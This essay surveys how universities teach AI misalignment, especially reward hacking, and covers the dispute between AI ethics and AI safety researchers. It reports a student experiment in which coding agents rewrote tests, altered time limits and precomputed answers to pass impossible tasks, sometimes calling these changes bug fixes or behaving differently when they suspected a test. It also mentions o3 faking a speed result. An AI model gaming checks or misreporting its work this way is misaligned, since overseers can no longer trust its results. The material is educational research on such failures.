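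A course can get a high rating without teaching misalignment, because bias audits and attacks on models also count as technical practice. Carnegie Mellon's 15-783 got a "yes", but Phan and colleagues list its topics as privacy, poisoned training data, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and unfamiliar conditions. These topics are closer to misuse and malfunction than to misalignment.

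Phan and colleagues also designed a graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. In 2024, the course had 35 students and met for seven sessions of three and a half hours each, with no programming. One learning goal covered reward misspecification and the difference between outer alignment (choosing an objective that matches what people want) and inner alignment (getting a system to pursue that objective).

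For the midterm, each team chose a failure, such as reward misspecification or a chatbot's invented facts, and presented the risk, ways to test for it and one or two remedies. A team that chose the CoastRunners boat could have proposed comparing the boat's points with its finishing position. Teams could also have completed the assignment without analysing a misspecified reward, for example by choosing invented facts.

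### Where reward hacking appears in the schedule

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) for the first time that autumn. Its syllabus covers reward hacking, deception and scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own aims) in one session. UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) spends a whole class on reward hacking, two days after the class on reinforcement learning. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) covers misspecified rewards in its third week, and Stanford's *CS120* (2025) has a class on reward functions in its second.

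| Course | Closest session | Reading | What students produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Week 8, "Scheming, Reward Hacking & Deception" | An overview of reward hacking by Lilian Weng, papers on reward design and deception | A replication of a published result, then a paper and poster |
| UMass, spring 2026 | 13 February, "Reward hacking" | Usually two readings per class, with a written critique of each | Programming assignments and a project with experiments |
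| Princeton, spring 2025 | Week 3, on specifying rewards | A choice of papers, including the article by Krakovna and colleagues | Debates about papers and a team research project |
| Stanford, autumn 2025 | Week 2, "Reward Functions, Alignment, and Human Preferences" | Mainly technical research papers | Quizzes and a project, which can be experiments, a literature review or policy recommendations |

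UMass teaches reward hacking in the most technical context. Several later classes cover inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback, so students study possible remedies in detail. Princeton's debates give students more practice in argument. One student presents a paper, two defend it and two criticize it, and the critics have to say which experiments are missing. The rest of the class rates the paper before and after the debate.

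Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) included a lab on specification gaming on the first afternoon. Students worked with grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The lab also covered goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere. IIT Kharagpur (2026) offered a safety course that included reward functions and the "hardness of alignment", though Mittal and colleagues had found little material on misalignment in India in 2025.

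Reward hacking is also taught outside safety courses. *Reward Hacking*, a lecture by Hasegawa-Johnson in a general AI course at the University of Illinois, gives the example of a program that learns to play pinball by nudging the table forever so that the ball keeps crossing a scoring switch. The lecture also covers Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It recommends frequent audits, using methods from research on detecting discrimination by internet platforms, which connects reward hacking with a standard topic in ethics courses.

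The lecture also uses a less suitable example, a chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The slides don't show that the chatbot gained any reward by encouraging him, so the case could equally be a malfunction.

Not every safety course concentrates on misalignment. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) spends most of its later weeks on attacks, privacy, detecting AI-written text and watermarking. One class covers "safety alignment", but no class title mentions reward hacking. "Existential Threats of AI" comes under "Societal Risks" and includes a discussion called "AI Doomers vs Boomers". A student could do a lot of technical work in the course and still see misaligned systems as mainly speculative.

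### One experiment from start to finish

In Harvard's AI safety course, a group of about four students volunteered most weeks to run an experiment and present it in 15 minutes. Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that this worked well, partly because students also presented approaches that had failed. For the session on reward hacking, the syllabus suggested showing how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead to lying. The students wrote about their experiment in *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*.

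The students asked whether a coding agent would accept failure if it could only succeed by cheating. Each agent had to write a program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit, and it could edit every file, including the tests. The students shortened the limit in four steps. At the last two steps, no program in the required language could pass without cheating.

The students also varied the instructions. Some agents faced no threat, some were told that their abilities would be restricted if they failed, and some that they would be shut down and replaced. Half of the prompts prohibited changes to the tests, the time limit or the scoring. Four time limits, three threat conditions and two versions of the rules made 24 combinations, and the students ran each one once with each of four models.

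Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that agents would cheat much more once the task became impossible and would not cheat while an honest solution was easy. They then used automatic checks for altered files and other tricks, and inspected the results by hand.

| Model | Cheated, task possible (12 runs) | Cheated, task impossible (12 runs) | Cheats it acknowledged as dishonest |
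|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both predictions held, although Llama rarely cheated. Every model cheated at least once despite the prohibition. GPT-5 mini sometimes prepared the answers in advance and reasoned that this was allowed because it had not modified the tests. Other agents changed the time limit and described the change as a bug fix.

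The evidence about threats is much weaker. The students found somewhat more cheating under threat for three of the models, but each model had only four impossible runs at each threat level, so one run could change a rate by 25 percentage points.

The effect of the prohibition is also hard to interpret. In eight of its 24 runs, all with the prohibition, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it might be in a test. It cheated less under the prohibition, but perhaps partly because it identified the task as a possible test of its honesty. The students recognized that asking the agents to consider all possibilities was leading, so they ran a second round with more neutral prompts.

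An ethics student would learn a lot from doing this experiment, which requires students to define cheating before counting instances of it and to look for evidence that separates a dishonest shortcut from a well-meant repair. It also makes the argument about machine agency more concrete. An agent's written reasoning is evidence about why it changed a file, but the students warn that an agent might not always "say what it thinks".

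A safety student who did only this experiment would miss other questions, because nobody depends on the sorted list and everyone can agree that the agent should sort it honestly. With the health software, choosing the target was a large part of the problem, and patients suffered the consequences. An instructor could raise such questions by having the agent sort a waiting list for surgery. Students would then have to decide who should come first, who should make that decision and who would answer for a faked result.

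Harvard's course covered more than this experiment. Barak calls it a "tasting menu", with sessions on content policy, economics and military uses of AI as well as technical research.

### A course that adds law

A governance course can also cover the technical problem of misalignment. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, propose a one-semester course that combines technical foundations, ethics and law. It sorts AI failures into five types: flawed data, flawed goals, poor generalization to new conditions, human misunderstanding or misuse, and weak governance.

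The course explains these failures through the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, which may follow its instructions without serving the principal's interests. The unit on flawed goals covers proxy objectives and reward hacking, and uses "patient health" as its example of a goal that is hard to measure.

Another example in the same unit is a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so the lower risk came from the treatment, not the asthma. This is a useful warning about learning from records, but, like the bias in the health software, it isn't reward hacking.

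Related material appears under two other types of failure, with Goodhart's law under generalization and models that hide their misbehaviour from monitors under governance. Students may not realize that these can be parts of the same problem, but the arrangement does direct them to different remedies, such as better metrics and closer monitoring.

The legal part of the course covers the EU AI Act, which requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. A class could discuss whether such rules would expose a trick like o3's faked speed. A human overseer could probably detect it from a log of the program's actions, but not from the final score alone. The material on Chinese law is less relevant to objectives because much of it concerns privacy, data transfers and intellectual property.

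### What students say they learned

The evidence on learning comes mostly from students' own reports. Of the 35 students on the Japanese course, 19 answered a voluntary survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least "somewhat" achieved the aim of learning about ethics and safety reasoning, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Because the other 16 students did not answer, the share of the whole class who would report at least "somewhat" achieving the aim could be from 46% to 91%.

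Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond. They didn't test students before and after the course or have anyone grade the final reports blind. The survey questions also combined ethics and safety, so the answers can't show whether students understood reward misspecification. One team's project became a workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but that is weak evidence of how the rest of the class did.

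In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 35 of the course's 65 students rated it, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5. One student who arrived interested in algorithmic bias, privacy and the environment said the course clarified how technical research related to those concerns. Another complained that it took industry research "as gospel" and left too little time for debate.

*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that the course helped students distinguish speculative concerns from concrete technical challenges. However, this finding comes from a ChatGPT summary of 21 responses from a class of 69, and the summary doesn't give the number of students who made the point.

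Students' work could provide better evidence of what they learned than their opinions. Harvard's midterm asked them to reproduce a published safety result and add a variation, which is hard without engaging with the experiment. But the course encouraged students to use AI tools, and the teaching assistant warns that the tools may eventually make such assignments too easy. UMass also allows AI for assignments but gives frequent in-class quizzes without it, which should show more clearly what students know.

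### Who takes these courses

The teaching assistant for Harvard's course reports that 274 people filled in an interest form, about four times the number who ended up in the class. According to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Harvard and MIT students had to complete a "Homework Zero" to apply, replicating a result on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

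The syllabus also required proofs, probability, basic machine learning and the ability to train a neural network. Even so, Barak describes a class that included law students and undergraduates. In the official evaluation, 22 students said they took the course as an elective, and 14 said it met a requirement of their degree or department. That doesn't mean the course was compulsory for anyone, because students could tick more than one reason and an optional course can count towards a requirement.

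UMass has no formal prerequisites but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning. Stanford's CS120 is more practical for a philosophy student because it offers an optional technical recap and accepts projects without experiments. Oxford opened its lectures to all students but reserved the labs for one doctoral programme, so a philosophy student could learn about specification gaming in the lectures but would have had to try the lab exercises alone.

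Student groups offer an easier way into the subject. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from MAIA, a student group at MIT, is an eight-week reading programme with no work outside the meetings. Its second session, *Week 2*, covers proxy objectives, specification gaming and reward hacking. These groups can also attract outside money. Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for a student-run AI safety organization at Berkeley. But voluntary groups probably appeal most to students who already take the subject seriously, so they may not reach many who think of it as science fiction.

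The total number of students who take AI safety courses is unknown. Muzny and colleagues' count of required courses doesn't help, because it didn't list safety courses separately. Harvard's 274 forms show strong demand at two unusually selective universities, but some of the people who filled them out may have lost interest before applying. There is also no figure for how many students take both an ethics course and a safety course, so it is unclear how many study misalignment only in an ethics class, if at all.

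## The dispute over what AI ethics courses should teach

Students who never take a safety course will study misalignment only if an ethics instructor includes it. Many instructors have reasons to leave it out, some of which come from a long-running dispute between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. Most of the arguments in that dispute are about research funding and public policy, and not all of them apply to a course.

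### Two research communities

AI safety and AI ethics researchers tend to explain the same failure differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that perpetuate old inequalities.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of them (9.5%) contained keywords from both fields.

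They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, with a tie between any two who had written together. Of the ties, 83.1% joined authors from the same field. The share was 73.5% among ties involving a safety author and 68.2% among ties involving an ethics author. The overall share can be higher than both because a tie between the fields counts once overall but lowers both of the separate shares. The three figures fit together if, for every 100 ties between safety authors, there were about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the fields:

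(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 0.83

If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the result would have been about half.

The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. The calculation above has no category for authors who work in both fields, but Roytburg and Miller counted 51% of the network as such authors. They seem to have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one field. Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random.

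This separation may help explain why ethics courses cover bias so much more consistently than misalignment. That is an inference, because Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and have no data on teaching. It assumes that instructors mostly assign work from their own field and that most people who teach AI ethics are closer to the ethics side. Both assumptions are plausible, but a larger supply of teaching materials on bias, which Hillis and colleagues suggested as the explanation, would produce the same pattern. Most of the US syllabus counts also covered courses that predate most of these papers.

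### Reading lists that follow departments

In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) provide the closest evidence that academic divisions reach the classroom. They surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities, again starting from Fiesler's list, and could read the full syllabus for 84. Computer science departments taught 83 of the 254 courses, more than any other kind of department. Science and engineering departments taught about 44%, while the humanities, social sciences and professional schools taught about 52%.

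The reading lists differed by department. Courses in the humanities and social sciences often assigned Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, and rarely anything by computer scientists. Computer science courses often assigned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and general textbooks on computing ethics. Raji and colleagues also found that the computer science readings usually treated ethical problems as matters of engineering responsibility or of controlling systems that have unintended consequences. The humanities readings focused more on the people who make decisions about algorithms and the people affected by them.

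This supports the assumption that instructors assign work from their own field, although the study doesn't report how many syllabi included each book. It also suggests that the two kinds of course presented the subject differently. A communication student might never have read about a machine with the wrong goal, while a computer science student might have read about one in Bostrom's book, which is mainly about machines that don't exist yet.

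Raji and colleagues criticized computer science for shutting out other disciplines, which they call "exclusionary pedagogy". They were not asking for more material on misalignment. Of the 254 courses, none explicitly discussed the limits of its own discipline's approach, and only one taught methods from the humanities and social sciences to supplement computational thinking. Five allowed teaching across disciplines or had prerequisites loose enough for students from various majors. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the researchers couldn't read a syllabus for two-thirds of the courses.

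They also object to the ideal of the "ethical unicorn", an engineer who studies a little social science and then expects to solve social problems alone. In their view, harm often results from decisions by executives or sales staff that engineers never see.

### The case for keeping misalignment marginal

The argument for giving misalignment little or no time in an ethics course has four premises:

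1. AI already harms identifiable people, for example through biased software.
2. Ethics courses have few hours, and these harms don't get enough of them.
3. Talk of runaway machines distracts from the responsibility of companies.
4. Predictions about AI date quickly.

The argument combines points from several writers, most of whom were discussing research or policy rather than courses.

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The legal scholar Ryan Calo responded that people should focus on privacy, bias and environmental effects, because these "are actually happening". *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes this response and several like it.

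Calo's contrast is a reason to put bias ahead of extinction, but not ahead of reward hacking, which is also happening now. Comparing the damage would make a better argument for putting bias first. o3's faked speed gave METR a false measurement, while the health software kept sick people from getting extra care. That difference justifies spending more time on bias than on reward hacking, but not leaving reward hacking out.

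Critics of AI ethics courses say that even the standard topics get shallow treatment. Weuts and colleagues find that AI ethics programmes pay too little attention to historical injustice and the structures of power behind technology. A contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) who studied syllabi concluded that most undergraduate computer science ethics classes support the status quo, and that their instructors often have little training in ethics or critical race theory.

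How much this matters depends on the length of the course. One class on reward hacking would take up 3.6% of a 14-week course with 28 classes, but half of the ethics time in a technical course with only two ethics sessions. An instructor with two sessions could reasonably spend both on bias and privacy. With 28 classes, a class on reward hacking would take up little of the course, and spending 20 minutes on the CoastRunners boat during the class on the health software would take up even less.

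**Distraction.** This premise can mean that runaway machines take attention away from present harms, or that they take the blame away from companies.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, doubts that attention to AI safety comes at the expense of AI ethics. It would if the total attention paid to AI's risks were fixed, but ethics may gain too if safety warnings make people more concerned about AI in general. Häggström cites two early studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after a wave of news about the risk of extinction from AI. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström, who sympathizes more with the safety side, calls neither study conclusive.

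The reply works less well for a course than for the news, because the number of classes doesn't grow when students become more worried about AI.

The concern about blame is harder to dismiss. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the Distributed AI Research Institute, presents a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, likewise locate the problem in the systems, the companies behind them and compliant governments, not in the ethics of individual users. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously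 but think that extreme positions, such as those about superintelligence, weaken the governance of AI.

This criticism would be fair if a lecturer said only that "the AI cheated", but explaining the cheating means covering decisions people made, such as what the company rewarded, who gave the agent access to the tests and whether anyone checked its work. Learning about those decisions would help students ask the company better questions.

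Gebru and Torres's own recommendation also gives instructors a reason to teach the subject. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of on AGI. The boat had a defined task in a single game and still pursued the wrong objective. Anyone writing a safety protocol for a narrow system needs to know that this can happen.

Sætra and Danaher suggest evaluating a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. A company may gain from talking about a danger whether or not the danger is real. Students should ask who gains, but they can't learn from the answer whether a model games its tests. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would reject this separation because they see choosing which risks to evaluate as political in itself. An instructor who agrees with those critics could still teach reward hacking and have students discuss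 who chose to study it and why.

Häggström's essay provides good evidence that predictions about AI go out of date quickly. As late as 2021, forecasters tended to think AI capable of challenging human control was decades away, but by 2024 many expected it in less than ten years. Lecture notes that gave the earlier estimates would have been out of date within three years.

Reassuring predictions become outdated just as fast. A student who learned from Coeckelbergh in 2020 that nothing like general AI was close would have needed a correction. Findings about particular models also age, and few people will care in 2030 how often GPT-5 passed impossible tests. Explanations last longer because they can apply to many systems. The same explanation covers the boat's behaviour in 2016 and o3's in 2025, and a student could learn it once and apply it to later systems.

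Raji and colleagues' study suggests a further reason for caution about how misalignment is taught and by whom. If computer scientists add it to courses that already neglect other disciplines, students may become more convinced that ethics is a branch of engineering. Among other changes, Raji and colleagues recommend concrete case studies, joint courses and projects that bring together students from different fields. A faked test result could be one such case, with a programmer finding out what the agent did and a law student working out who owed the client what.

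### The case for teaching it

The first premise of the opposite case is that researchers and companies have now documented misaligned behaviour in products that people use. A sceptic can answer that neither the tests nor the incident reports show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. But a case can be worth teaching even if it isn't common, like the fatal crash that opened the Oulu course.

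Supporters also expect graduates to deploy AI agents at work. A programmer might let an agent edit a company's code, and a hospital manager might buy one to handle referrals. Each would have to decide what the agent may change and how to check its results.

Computer science students could reasonably learn about misalignment in a machine learning course instead. But few law or philosophy students take a course on reinforcement learning, though some of them will write the contracts and policies for these agents. These students have the most to gain from a class on misalignment in an ethics course, which could teach the idea with the boat example and no mathematics.

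The third premise is that assigning responsibility for a failure requires knowing what kind of failure it was. If an agent returns a faked result, the user may be to blame for asking for it, the developer for rewarding it, or the employer for not checking. Students who know only about malfunction and misuse would probably look for a bug or someone misusing the agent.

This premise is too strong as stated. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that it was careless. Knowing the technical cause also isn't always enough to assign blame. Raji and colleagues discuss the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. A royal commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper and others, but a later study of the organizations involved put more weight on confusing contracts. Investigators of a misaligned agent would similarly need both the technical record and the history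 of who decided what. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that people who don't know how a system failed will often blame the wrong party and have trouble preventing the next failure.

Some instructors may resist teaching this material because they associate AI safety with predictions of human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that this association is misleading. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead people who reject the predictions to oppose safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with work on systems that bypass their reward signals.

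The review shows that safety research covers much more than extinction, but it gives weaker support for teaching misalignment. An instructor could spend weeks on its most common topics, including malfunctions caused by noisy data, without mentioning a wrong objective. Even the category called "system misspecification" includes poor modelling choices and privacy violations. The search terms also influenced the result, since "robust" would have brought in many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search in November 2023, before most measurements of reward hacking in language models. They also largely excluded preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of misalignment happens.

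### Reward hacking without takeover forecasts

An instructor can reject predictions of an AI takeover and still teach reward hacking. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) comes close to this position. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over generative AI, has little reason to flatter the industry. Butterick thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from a malignant machine, and complains that malignant-machine scenarios frighten people without pointing to realistic policies.

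The objections to teaching misalignment don't apply equally to the two topics.

| Objection | Forecasts of a takeover | Reward hacking in existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| It is speculative | Applies, since forecasts depend on future abilities and goals | Does not apply, since researchers have recorded it |
| It dates quickly | Applies to estimates of when and how likely | Applies to the rates for particular models, much less to the explanation |
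| It shifts blame from companies | Applies if the class treats the machine as the only culprit | Applies less if the class asks who set the reward |
| It takes time from other topics | Applies | Applies |

The two topics are still connected. Häggström sets out the basic argument for existential risk in three claims:

1. People can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
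2. They can do so fairly soon.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop very different ones and put them before human welfare.

Reward hacking is some evidence for the third claim, but not for the first two, because it shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted even when the developers meant well. It also doesn't show that a system would have lasting goals of its own, since an agent that cheats on one test may have no plans beyond it. Rejecting the first two claims is therefore no reason to doubt that coding agents game their tests.

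A course might still spend some time on the forecasts. Häggström points out that leaving the risk out would be a serious mistake if it is real, and argues that "long-term" is a misleading name for something many experts expect within a decade. Sætra and Danaher offer a way to decide how much time to spend. They chart risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate extinction from runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in impact. They then apply the principle of proportionality, under which the effort spent on a risk should reflect its level.

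The chart alone can't settle the matter, because a small probability of an enormous harm can outweigh a near certainty of a smaller one, and people disagree about the probability. But Sætra and Danaher's list of things to assess also includes how much control of the risk could be improved. This favours teaching undergraduates about reward hacking, because a new graduate can protect an agent's test files in the first week of a job but has few ways to reduce the chance of a takeover.

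Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a position that would suit such a course, though they don't discuss teaching. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organizations, which they expect to change more slowly than the technology. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

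Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI can automate AI research, as many forecasts of superintelligence assume it will. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They argue that AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

They call alignment "only one part" of the defences society needs and say resilience is the most neglected part. In a class on the coding agent that rewrites its tests, students could apply this by assuming that no developer will ever fully train the habit away. They would then have to decide which files the agent may access, who reviews its work, and how the company would recover if a faked result reached a customer.
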